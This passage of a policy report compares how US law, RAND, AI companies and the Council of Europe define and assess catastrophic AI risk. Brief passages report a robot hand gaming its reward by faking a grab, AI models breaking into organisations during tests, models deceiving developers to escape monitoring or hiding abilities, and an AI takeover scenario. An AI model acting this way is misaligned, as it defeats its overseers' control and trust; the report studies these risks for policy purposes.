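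Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study in which experts would agree on a better scale. That would probably make the levels more consistent, but it would not answer Cremer and Kemp's objection. AI experts may know more than other people about how likely an authoritarian takeover is, but they have no special authority on how many lives it would be worth sacrificing to prevent one. The public's views may well be inconsistent too, but governments already make such trade-offs when they set budgets, and voters can remove them for it.

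A better survey would ask experts for the chance of each kind of harm separately and let others weigh them. A government that cared most about democracy could then use the estimate for democratic collapse, and an insurer the one for financial loss. But each expert, who now gives ten numbers per risk (five for each scenario), would have to give a hundred. Asking only about the top level would reduce that to 20 but would lose most of what the experts think about smaller harms.

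## The United States' Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act and what followed

In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Act required a risk assessment that included AI. The researchers who assessed AI decided not to give a percentage, unlike the MIT panel, which gave one for every risk. The Act also required a plan for keeping civilians alive if infrastructure and state governments failed at the same time, but there is much less evidence of that plan.

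### What Congress ordered

Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Neither definition contains figures. Congress gave six examples of threats without naming AI: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and the misuse or accidental effects of emerging technologies.

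The threshold for a "catastrophic incident" is much lower. The term means a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or severe disruption to the economy, national morale or government functions "in an area". A bad hurricane would qualify, and an attack like NotPetya probably would too, even if nobody died. The difference matters because Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk, but the plan it ordered is for catastrophic incidents.

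The assessment was due within a year, and then every ten years. The homeland security secretary had to give Congress expert estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. Congress also asked for an estimate for each threat "where reasonably feasible and credible", and a list of possible threats that included very unlikely ones. A ten-year cycle is fine for supervolcanoes but too slow for AI, and the next assessment is not due until December 2033.

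As first introduced in the Senate, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 would have set up a committee of agencies. The final law instead gave the job to the homeland security secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), who both have many other duties.

### RAND's assessment of six hazards

FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security gave the work to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed published research on all six threats and concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. The 30-year figures below are RAND's estimates, converted to the period that Congress chose.

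| Hazard | Likelihood | Change over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | One supereruption in about 15,000 years, or 0.2% in 30 years | Constant or falling |
| Asteroid or comet | One global disaster in about 10 million years, or 0.0003% in 30 years | Constant or falling |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Rising |
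| Pandemic | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase; little evidence on engineered ones | Rising |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

Congress had asked for a combined 30-year risk estimate, but Willis and colleagues did not list one among their tasks. A combined figure would have meant little, because it would have depended mostly on which estimate of nuclear war risk they chose.

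The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment judged each hazard by four kinds of consequence. Mortality ranges from millions of deaths or fewer up to billions. Ecosystem instability is damage to the natural systems that people depend on, and societal instability is disruption to economies and governments. Reduced human capability, an idea taken from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is the loss of things such as bodily health, ties to other people or control over one's surroundings. For the last three, the assessment also considered how far the harm would spread and whether it would last years, decades or centuries.

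Willis and colleagues included categories such as reduced human capability because a risk that killed relatively few people could still bring civil society to a halt. A worldwide surveillance state that killed few people, for example, would rank low on mortality but high on reduced human capability. They also interpreted the Act as covering harm that builds up slowly, although Congress wrote of "events or incidents".

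Unlike the MIT scale, this one doesn't imply that a given number of deaths is equivalent to a given sum of money, but a government also can't use it to judge whether a surveillance state would be worse than a pandemic. It is much vaguer about institutions than about deaths. The mortality levels increase roughly tenfold at each step, while societal instability is described only as economic losses of "varying extents" and governance failures of "varying degrees", so two analysts could easily rate the same coup differently.

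### How AI could worsen other disasters

Willis and colleagues treated AI mainly as something that makes other disasters more likely or more severe, because software, unlike an asteroid or a nuclear weapon, has no physical effect of its own. AI might give useful information to people who want to cause harm, or it might malfunction in an important system.

A system can malfunction when developers reward it for something slightly different from what they want. In a 2017 experiment, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand to grab a ball by having a human observer reward success. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grabbing and earned the same reward.

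RAND thought the least likely nuclear scenario was a badly designed AI system setting off a weapon by itself. It was more worried that faulty software would falsely report an incoming strike and a leader would retaliate. An aggressor might also strike first because it wrongly trusted AI to find all of its rival's missiles.

The evidence on biological and chemical weapons was more concrete. In 2022, researchers changed a drug-discovery model to reward toxicity, and it generated new molecules for chemical weapons. Another study found that a chatbot had suggested a cover story for obtaining a pandemic agent. But making a weapon also requires equipment and skill.

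AI could damage the environment if, for example, a system maximised crop yields without accounting for forests. AI could also help people manage resources better. RAND thought the use of AI was about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as people were without it.

AI could also amplify risks to institutions. A software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in one day in 2012, and faster AI trading could cause larger losses before anyone intervened. Attackers might send households fake discounts that shift their electricity use into peak hours and cause blackouts. In RAND's view, whether such disruptions became a global catastrophe would depend more on how fragile and connected the systems were than on any revolutionary ability of AI.

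RAND discussed "global human disempowerment" separately. In this scenario, an AI system far more capable than people permanently takes power and resources from them. Willis and colleagues called the likelihood over a century unknowable and found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next 30 years.

That judgement is weaker now in one respect. In 2024, the idea that an AI system might act against outsiders without anyone intending it was mostly theoretical, but by 2026 Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations during tests. Those break-ins were very far from a takeover, but they are evidence about whether developers can control their systems, which the scenario partly depends on. RAND's doubts also apply less to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and Douglas describe, because it does not require a superintelligent system to seize anything.

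### Why RAND gave no probability for AI

Deep uncertainty means that analysts do not know, or can't agree on, how a problem works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Willis and colleagues thought AI risk was deeply uncertain for several reasons. If AI mainly makes nuclear war or pandemics more likely, its risk is at least as hard to estimate as theirs. There are also hardly any data on AI catastrophes, and much depends on safety choices that people have yet to make.

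RAND reported surveys of AI researchers in which the median respondent, in both 2016 and 2022, gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect. RAND treated these answers as a record of what researchers believed, not as its own estimate. It also warned that low confidence in an estimate is not the same as a low probability, which is easy to forget when reading that there is "no compelling evidence".

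A government deciding how much to spend on safeguards may not need a precise estimate of the chance of disaster. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion AI disaster by a tenth. On financial grounds alone, it is worth buying if the initial chance is above 0.1%, since 0.1% × 0.1 × $10 trillion is $1 billion. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 20% could agree that the safeguard is worth buying, although they would still have to guess how well it works.

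RAND's list of ways to reduce each risk has a more serious weakness. It includes stockpiles of food and medicine for nuclear war, and evacuation for supervolcanoes. For AI, RAND describes response and recovery as "not applicable", because nobody knows what form a catastrophe would take. This is hard to reconcile with RAND's view that AI mostly worsens familiar disasters. If attackers used AI to black out a region, people there would need the same water and generators as after a storm.

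### The plan with no deadline

The Act's second half would have filled some of this gap. Congress told the homeland security secretary to add an annex to each of the federal government's main emergency plans. The annex has to explain how people would get food, water, shelter, basic communications, health care and public safety after a catastrophic incident.

Under the U.S. Code, the planners must assume that much of the country's critical infrastructure is offline, that state and local governments are overwhelmed or "largely inoperable", and that the military is too busy to help much. Few of the outside systems that helped Maersk recover from NotPetya would be left. The law mentions transport, communications, energy, health and water as sectors that might fail, but not payments, though planners could add them.

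Congress set no deadline for the annex, and the government does not appear to have published it. FEMA has to lead an exercise within a year after the annex is finished, and the secretary has to report to Congress within a year after the exercise, so neither is ever due if nobody writes the annex.

FEMA runs other national exercises. The 2020 exercise focused on cybersecurity, but FEMA cancelled most of it because of COVID-19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises*. Another began in April 2026. Legis1, citing an analysis by the same service, reports that the government has no formal system for tracking what it learns from these exercises. An agency could discover the same weakness several times without anyone having to fix it.

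### A risk register for infrastructure

*Executive Order 14239*, which President Donald Trump signed in March 2025, moved much of the responsibility for preparedness to states, local governments and individuals. It also ordered a National Risk Register within 240 days (by mid-November 2025). Like its British counterpart, the register would cover many kinds of danger, but its numbers would also guide federal budgets, intelligence work and private investment.

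Trump wanted the register to quantify "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure and the people who use it. Read literally, this leaves out accidents such as the CrowdStrike outage, which was neither natural nor malicious. The slow weakening of a court or a free press would also be hard to include. His order excluded disinformation policies from its review of infrastructure policy and sent them to a separate process on free speech.

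The order required a resilience strategy within 90 days, but the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) came out about a year late, in June 2026. It describes the register, which was due seven months earlier, as a future step. It mentions AI only as a technology to build and use. It says officials should base their numbers on realistic assessments and avoid "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios".

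There is a good case for that rule, because a budget based on every imaginable disaster would be useless. But Congress had asked for a list that included very unlikely threats, and officials could use the word "speculative" to exclude almost any AI risk that has not yet happened.

Both documents call for moving away from all-hazards planning, in which officials prepare for many kinds of emergency at once. The White House argues that this approach has reached its limits and that targeted investments would give taxpayers better value. Targeted investment is a poor fit for AI because nobody knows which kind of disaster to target, though it may be right for floods, where records show which towns need protection.

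### Changes at the emergency and cybersecurity agencies

On the fourth day of his second term, Trump called for FEMA to be dissolved in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). The council he appointed to review the agency missed its deadline in November 2025 (News From The States' *Trump’s FEMA council misses deadline for report on agency overhaul*). According to KPMG's summary, *Navigating the FEMA Review Council Final Report* (2026), the council's final report proposed that state and local governments lead at every stage of a disaster, while FEMA concentrates on standards, coordination and help in catastrophes. Members of Congress have proposed their own reforms, which the Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026) describes.

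In principle, this division of labour is compatible with the 2022 Act, since FEMA would still handle the worst events. However, the Act directs planners to assume that state governments have largely stopped working, and a disaster of that kind would destroy more of the country's preparedness if more of it depended on the states. FEMA might also be less ready for a catastrophe if its staff rarely responded to smaller disasters.

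Federal disaster assistance already had problems, and GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, put it on its High-Risk List in February 2025. In *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, NRDC, an environmental advocacy group, blames a backlog worth billions of dollars on a later rule that required the homeland security secretary to approve payments above $100,000. The threshold had been $25 million. NRDC strongly opposes the changes.

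The most important change at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was the end of arrangements that had let companies and officials discuss matters such as attacks confidentially since 2006. The Department of Homeland Security ended them in March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Private firms own much of the country's infrastructure, and confidentiality affects what they tell the government because reporting an attack can harm their reputation or expose them to legal trouble. The administration also proposed budgets that would shrink CISA's partnerships with industry.

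Officials were considering a replacement in early 2026. Opinions differ on how well the old partnerships worked, and some of those partnerships attracted little interest. But a company that finds a fault in widely used software has less reason to warn the government early if the conversation might become public.

### An intelligence assessment without election interference

In March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published its annual assessment of threats to the country. It covers cyber attacks in some detail and calls China the most active cyber threat to American networks. Its section on AI says people must stay in control of the technology, but deals mainly with military uses and competition with China. For the first time since 2017, the assessment did not mention foreign threats to elections, according to The Record's *US intelligence chief grilled on absence of election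 threats in security assessment*.

At a Senate hearing, the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, whether this meant there was no foreign threat to the midterm elections that November. Gabbard replied that the assessment "matches the prioritization of threats". Warner said the omission did not mean the threat had disappeared, and that the intelligence agencies were no longer allowed to speak honestly about it. The Record reported that critics also pointed to cuts at CISA and to the lack of a chief at the centre that tracks foreign influence.

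Gabbard's reply would be fair if the agencies had judged other threats more serious, since any such list has to leave things out. But the assessment was supposed to concentrate on the coming year, and the midterms were less than eight months away. Gabbard did not explain how officials had ranked the threats, so outsiders could not tell whether the danger had fallen or officials had merely stopped writing about it. Four months later, Britain added interference in democratic processes to its own register.

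The Center for Climate & Security (2026) made a similar complaint about climate change. It said that Gabbard had gutted the office covering the subject, and quoted her explanation that the office had pushed a "political agenda". If officials drop subjects for political reasons, an assessment becomes much less useful for preparedness, because readers can no longer assume that a risk missing from it is low.

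The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Its leader is Jay Clayton, by then director of national intelligence. Intelligence agencies are well placed to watch foreign AI programmes, but they do not deliver food or restore power, so a task force under their director cannot replace the annex. The 2022 Act does not name that director among the officials to be consulted, so someone would have to connect the two efforts.

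### What the Federation of American Scientists proposed

Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945. In May 2026 it published *Converging Risks*, a framework for AI risk based on workshops with more than 300 people. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the work.

The framework treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. In a cyber attack, the threat is the attackers and what they can do, the vulnerability is the weakness they exploit, and the consequence is the damage. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, threat and vulnerability together determine how likely a harm is. Separating them shows a government where it could intervene, which RAND's verdict of deep uncertainty alone does not. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that the separation works less well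 if people lose control of an AI system, because poor oversight is then both a vulnerability and the source of the threat.

The report also describes three views of AI's future: that it is overhyped, that it is a powerful but normal technology, or that it could become autonomous and escape human control. The Federation favours policies that make sense under more than one of these views. It suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind and whether that evidence would arrive in time to act, a problem the Romanian court also faced.

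A shorter companion, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, sets out recommendations for policymakers. Several would need money or legislation from Congress:

- The government would hire more technical staff and test AI systems as people actually use them, including under attack.
- Developers of the most capable systems would face rules on security, access, transparency and incident reporting, with a leading role for CAISI, a federal centre that tests AI.
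- High-stakes uses would need independent evaluation and a human supervisor who can really intervene.
- Public policy would speed up defensive uses of AI and restrict access to the most dangerous capabilities.

The most useful recommendation may be to track a few early-warning indicators, such as how long AI systems can work on their own and how much AI research they can do. The Federation of American Scientists wants changes in these indicators to lead to a response, but it does not specify in its briefing what levels should trigger one. Without agreed levels, officials could keep putting off a response for years as an indicator rises.

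The Federation also recommends investing in crisis response and backup systems for when prevention fails. Congress has already ordered part of this. Congress could set a date for the 2022 annex, which would also give the exercise and the report their first real deadlines.

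## Laws and company policies that define catastrophe by deaths and dollars

When Congress defined global catastrophic risk in 2022, it gave no figures. Three states (California, New York and Illinois) have since written figures into law, though only for advanced AI. They call a risk catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The companies that build the models have their own definitions, most of which set a much higher threshold or give no figure.

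### One definition in three states

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June. It covered "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage (TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*). New York's governor negotiated an amendment, signed in March 2026, that replaced this definition with California's (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Illinois adopted the same definition in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026.

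Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the number of victims or the cost is only one condition. The harm must also come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
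- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. Falls in share prices do not count as damage.

These thresholds are low for a catastrophe. Britain's 2023 risk register would rate fifty-one deaths as only a "moderate" impact. The state laws imply a value of $20 million per person, which is fairly close to the US Department of Transportation's $13.7 million and far above the $100,000 implied by the MIT survey's top level. Their thresholds for deaths and dollars are therefore more consistent with each other than the survey's, although the laws count a serious injury the same as a death.

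The laws are less exact about probability. They require a risk to be "foreseeable and material", but none defines how likely it must be to qualify. Two companies could both estimate a 1% chance of a deadly cyberattack and disagree about whether that risk is material.

### What the laws require

The table combines California's law with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They place the heaviest duties on large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

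| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

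If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers in every state must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send officials summaries of any catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before the public hears of it.

A safety framework has to describe how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, how it responds, and how it uses outside assessors. The company chooses its own danger levels, but once it has published the framework, the state can fine the company for not following it. This fits the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose recommendations the legislature endorsed in SB 53.

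California's final law does not include the requirement for annual audits from 2030 that an early State Assembly analysis describes. Illinois became the first state to require annual audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Auditors in Illinois will examine whether a company complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, but they do not have to decide whether its models are safe enough to release. No state requires a company to withhold a model that its own assessment finds dangerous.

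The maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue, because only companies with revenue above $500 million a year can be penalized. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical incidents, but they face no civil penalties for failing to do so.

Reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and any death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring are also reportable, even if no one is hurt, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

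The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 apparently fit none of these, since nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no concealment. On those facts, California could not have required a report, so an official relying only on mandatory reports would have missed one of the clearest early warnings of the year.

### How the companies define catastrophe

OpenAI has two frameworks with very different thresholds for severe harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which exists to comply with laws including California's, covers risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's own approach, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 500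 people would exceed the first framework's threshold for deaths but not reach the second's.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It gives no figures for deaths or dollars. Anthropic deals with statutory definitions in separate documents.

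Anthropic's policy sets more specific thresholds for what models can do. One is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. A higher one covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The others cover sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and AI that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up progress.

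Anthropic no longer commits to stopping development if it crosses a threshold. Earlier versions of its policy promised a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but any developer could make it, and if they all did, none would pause.

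The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. It also does not use numbers of deaths or dollars. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, models that resist human control and, since that version, harmful manipulation.

### OpenAI drops persuasion, and Google DeepMind adds manipulation

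OpenAI tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk from 2023 until April 2025. Under its original framework, a model reached the most dangerous level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Under the 2025 revision, OpenAI tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm. A risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible (The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). At least two of these criteria are a poor fit for slow damage to democracy, because such damage is hard to measure and nobody can tell early on whether it is irreversible.

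OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will still address persuasion, using its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the revision as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but argued that OpenAI should still track it. OpenAI's revised framework had created a list of research categories for dangers that the company could not yet assess well, such as models that hide their abilities. Adding persuasion to that list would have been a sensible compromise, because the evidence was unsettled and still is. Chatbots have been very persuasive in some experiments but much less so in everyday use.

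Five months later, Google DeepMind added a level to its framework for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company said this put into practice its earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people, and that it would keep working on ways to measure the danger. Both companies faced the same weak measurements, which OpenAI treated as a reason to leave persuasion out and Google DeepMind treated as a reason to study it within its framework.

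Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's documents through the company's compliance framework, which also has to satisfy a European code of practice based on a broader idea of systemic risk. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, but sets no tiers of danger for it, although every other category has three. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

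This is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend on what customers do with a model. It works less well if the model itself slants its answers, because that can happen without anyone misusing it, and the company would be monitoring its own product.

### Three invented scenarios

In the first scenario, an outage disables hospitals across a region for two days, and investigators link it to 60 deaths. In the second, fraudsters use AI-generated voices to steal $2 billion from a million people, an average of $2,000 each. In the third, a country's elections stop being fair over five years, with no single incident marking the change. Chatbots gradually come to favour the governing party, AI-written news replaces local reporters, and officials use AI to watch the opposition.

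The state laws define harms, while the company frameworks mostly define abilities that the companies test for before release. For the companies, the table therefore shows whether the framework is meant to prevent this kind of harm.

| Definition | Outage, 60 deaths | Fraud, $2 billion | Loss of fair elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws: over 50 people or $1 billion | Yes, if a model attacked without supervision | Only if it counts as one incident and the model acted without supervision | No |
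| OpenAI's compliance framework: over 50 deaths or $1 billion | Yes, if it was a cyberattack | Possibly, if it counts as one incident | Listed, but with no danger levels |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | Too small | Too small | No |
| Anthropic: no figures | Too small | Too small | No matching threshold |
| Google DeepMind: no figures | Possibly, as a cyberattack | Possibly, as manipulation | Possibly, if one model was manipulative enough |

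Whether the outage would meet the definition depends on its cause. If an AI agent attacked the hospitals' network on its own, the developer would have to report it. If the agent wrote a faulty update and a company released it, as CrowdStrike released its faulty file, the same 60 deaths would probably fall outside the definition. Criminals with capable AI assistants are among the most obvious dangers, but the deaths would also fall outside the definition if a criminal directed the model throughout the attack, because the clause on cyberattacks requires a lack of meaningful human oversight.

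The death toll might also be disputed, because researchers can usually only estimate it from death rates. If the estimate for one outage were 42 to 67 deaths, the range Neprash and colleagues gave for hospital ransomware, the developer could argue that the toll had not exceeded the threshold.

The fraud wave costs twice the financial threshold, but none of the state laws defines "a single incident". If one unsupervised agent ran the whole campaign, a prosecutor could argue that it was one large theft by false pretense. If thousands of criminals used several companies' models, the fraud would be a million separate thefts, each far below the threshold.

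The loss of fair elections meets none of the conditions in the state laws. It causes no deaths or property damage, is not a single incident and involves none of the listed acts. Lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to five would not change this. A separate exclusion would apply if the federal government were responsible and used lawful methods. Anthropic's plain-language definition might cover a worldwide collapse of democracy, but none of the company's capability thresholds concerns persuasion or elections.

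### Why legislators count deaths and dollars

Defining catastrophe by deaths and dollars lets a company know what the law requires before it releases a model, and gives a court something it can check. Lawyers can argue about whether an incident cost $900 million or $1.1 billion, but they would be arguing about evidence. If the law covered "serious damage to democracy", the attorney general would have to decide what a healthy democracy looks like, and would probably be a member of a political party with a stake in the answer. A narrow definition also protects speech, because officials can't call an unwelcome political argument a catastrophe.

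These definitions also keep the laws focused. The law firm Akerman expected the Illinois law to be consequential because it was modest and dealt with dangers that few people would argue against regulating. The political record supports this, since California's stricter bill failed, while the narrower one passed and two states copied its definition. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Its support could also be a sign that the laws require little of the company, but passing three similar laws is still better preparation than proposing an ambitious one that never takes effect.

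The death and dollar thresholds are clear, but in two of the three scenarios the result depends on the terms "material", "meaningful" and "single incident", whose meanings are unclear.

### Slow harms without an owner

The strongest objection concerns incentives. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that companies building AI do not bear the consequences of diffuse harm to society, so they have little reason to install adequate safeguards, and market forces are unlikely to change this. A developer would probably face lawsuits and lose customers if its model helped to kill 60 people, but it might lose nothing, and could even gain users, if its chatbot made voters slightly more cynical each year.

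Other laws cover parts of the problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* counts disinformation, surveillance and biased decisions among six categories of AI harm, and notes that legislators have passed measures on subjects ranging from deepfakes to rogue AI. But a ban on deceptive videos addresses them one at a time, and makes no one responsible for assessing the combined effect of thousands of lawful messages, slanted answers and newspaper closures on elections.

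The definitions could also become outdated. Scholars at the same institute use the term "governance misspecification" for a rule whose proxy stops working as intended, perhaps because technology changes. Fifty deaths in one incident is a proxy for what legislators fear from AI, and it would fail if the worst harm turned out to be gradual. California's technology department must report each year, first by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but its task does not include the definition of catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois ask their officials to recommend any changes to the law, so those officials have a better chance of noticing an outdated definition.

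Legislators could write measurable rules that cover more than deaths and dollars. For example, a law could require large developers to pay for the independent audits of chatbots' political answers that Velez and colleagues recommended, and to publish the results every year. Officials could check whether a company had complied without putting a dollar value on a fair election. The audits would cover only one cause of democratic decline, but someone would at least be responsible for addressing it.

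### Which legal measures experts thought would work

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, published by RAND in March 2026, reports a three-round Delphi study by Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar. They asked 24 American experts which of 11 kinds of legal and policy measures would give developers reason to make a catastrophe less likely. The study covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so its results do not apply to the gradual loss of elections.

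The experts were unsure whether most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and they became more sceptical about feasibility over successive rounds. They found incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, the most promising. They found the strictest measures the least promising. These were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the next five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues concluded that progress might depend on states, companies and non-profit organisations.

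The experts answered in January and February 2025, before any of the three laws had passed. About 17 months later, Illinois required the audits they had rated poorly. This is evidence that mandatory audits were politically realistic in at least one state. It does not show that audits reduce risk, and the first are not due until 2028.

A slightly earlier survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), was much more favourable. Its 76 experts assessed 27 measures and rated independent audits before a model's release among the highest. The two results can be reconciled because the earlier survey asked whether a measure would be effective and technically feasible, while RAND's experts also had to consider whether a legal requirement was desirable and likely to be adopted. Someone could reasonably think that audits work well but that a law requiring them would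 be badly written or never pass.

RAND suggested well-designed disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours for researchers who look for dangerous flaws, neither of which would need Congress. The state laws partly provide the first by requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these risks and report a danger. None of the three laws gives the same protection to outside researchers, who might be the first to notice a flaw but could still be sued for testing the model.

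## European methods that assess harm to rights and democracy

The American state laws do not cover the gradual loss of fair elections, because that harm cannot be measured in deaths or repair costs. European institutions often start from human rights law instead, which lets assessors rank harms without assigning them monetary values.

### Severity without a price

The usual test of a harm's severity comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011 and which BSR and Amnesty later applied to Facebook's conduct in Myanmar. The test considers the harm's scale, scope and "irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is for the people who suffer it, and scope is how many people it affects, now or later. A harm is irremediable to the extent that those people cannot be returned to their earlier position or an equivalent one.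 *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a UN guide to the principles, counts financial compensation only as far as it helps return them to that position.

Suppose an automated system wrongly removes a voter from the electoral roll. If this happens in January, officials can put the voter back before an election in May, and the harm is almost entirely reversible. If it happens the day before the election and nobody notices, the voter loses a vote that no payment can restore.

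According to the guide, severity is "the predominant factor" in human rights risk, and probability may help decide which problems to deal with first. An ordinary risk analysis would instead multiply the damage by its probability. Under the guide's approach, a rare but permanent harm can come ahead of a common one that is quickly fixed. This protects small groups, whose ruin might otherwise count for less than a modest saving for millions of people.

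Always giving priority to preventing irreversible harm can lead to choices that few people would defend. Suppose a government department can fix only one of two faults. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a death, and the second will almost certainly leave 50,000 families without money for a month. Under this rule, the department would have to fix the first. The UN's approach allows probability to be taken into account in such cases, but someone still has to judge how unlikely a death must be before other harms take priority.

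### HUDERIA step by step

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method, called HUDERIA, is built around the UN's three criteria, and both companies and public bodies can use it. A committee adopted the methodology in November 2024, and the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adds checklists for its first stage.

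A hypothetical benefits agency with two million claimants plans to use software that looks for signs of fraud and automatically stops payments to anyone it flags.

The agency would begin with a context-based risk analysis. Its staff would describe the system's purpose, its data and the people it could affect, then look for risk factors, conditions associated with a higher chance of harm. For example, old case records might reflect past discrimination, or caseworkers might lack the training to overrule the software. The staff would then make a first estimate of each possible harm's scale, scope (including how many people it reaches and how long its effects last), reversibility and probability for each affected group.

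The agency uses these estimates for triage. A system unlikely to affect anyone's rights needs no further assessment, and the agency should abandon one that is incompatible with those rights. The Council also suggests "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all. The agency would ask whether its data are good enough, whether it can afford proper safeguards, and whether an existing process, such as checks by caseworkers, would do the job with less risk.

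In the optional second stage, staff consult the people affected, especially those with little influence over the design. The staff first consider how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice. A software developer, for example, might not see that a payment two weeks late could make a claimant miss the rent.

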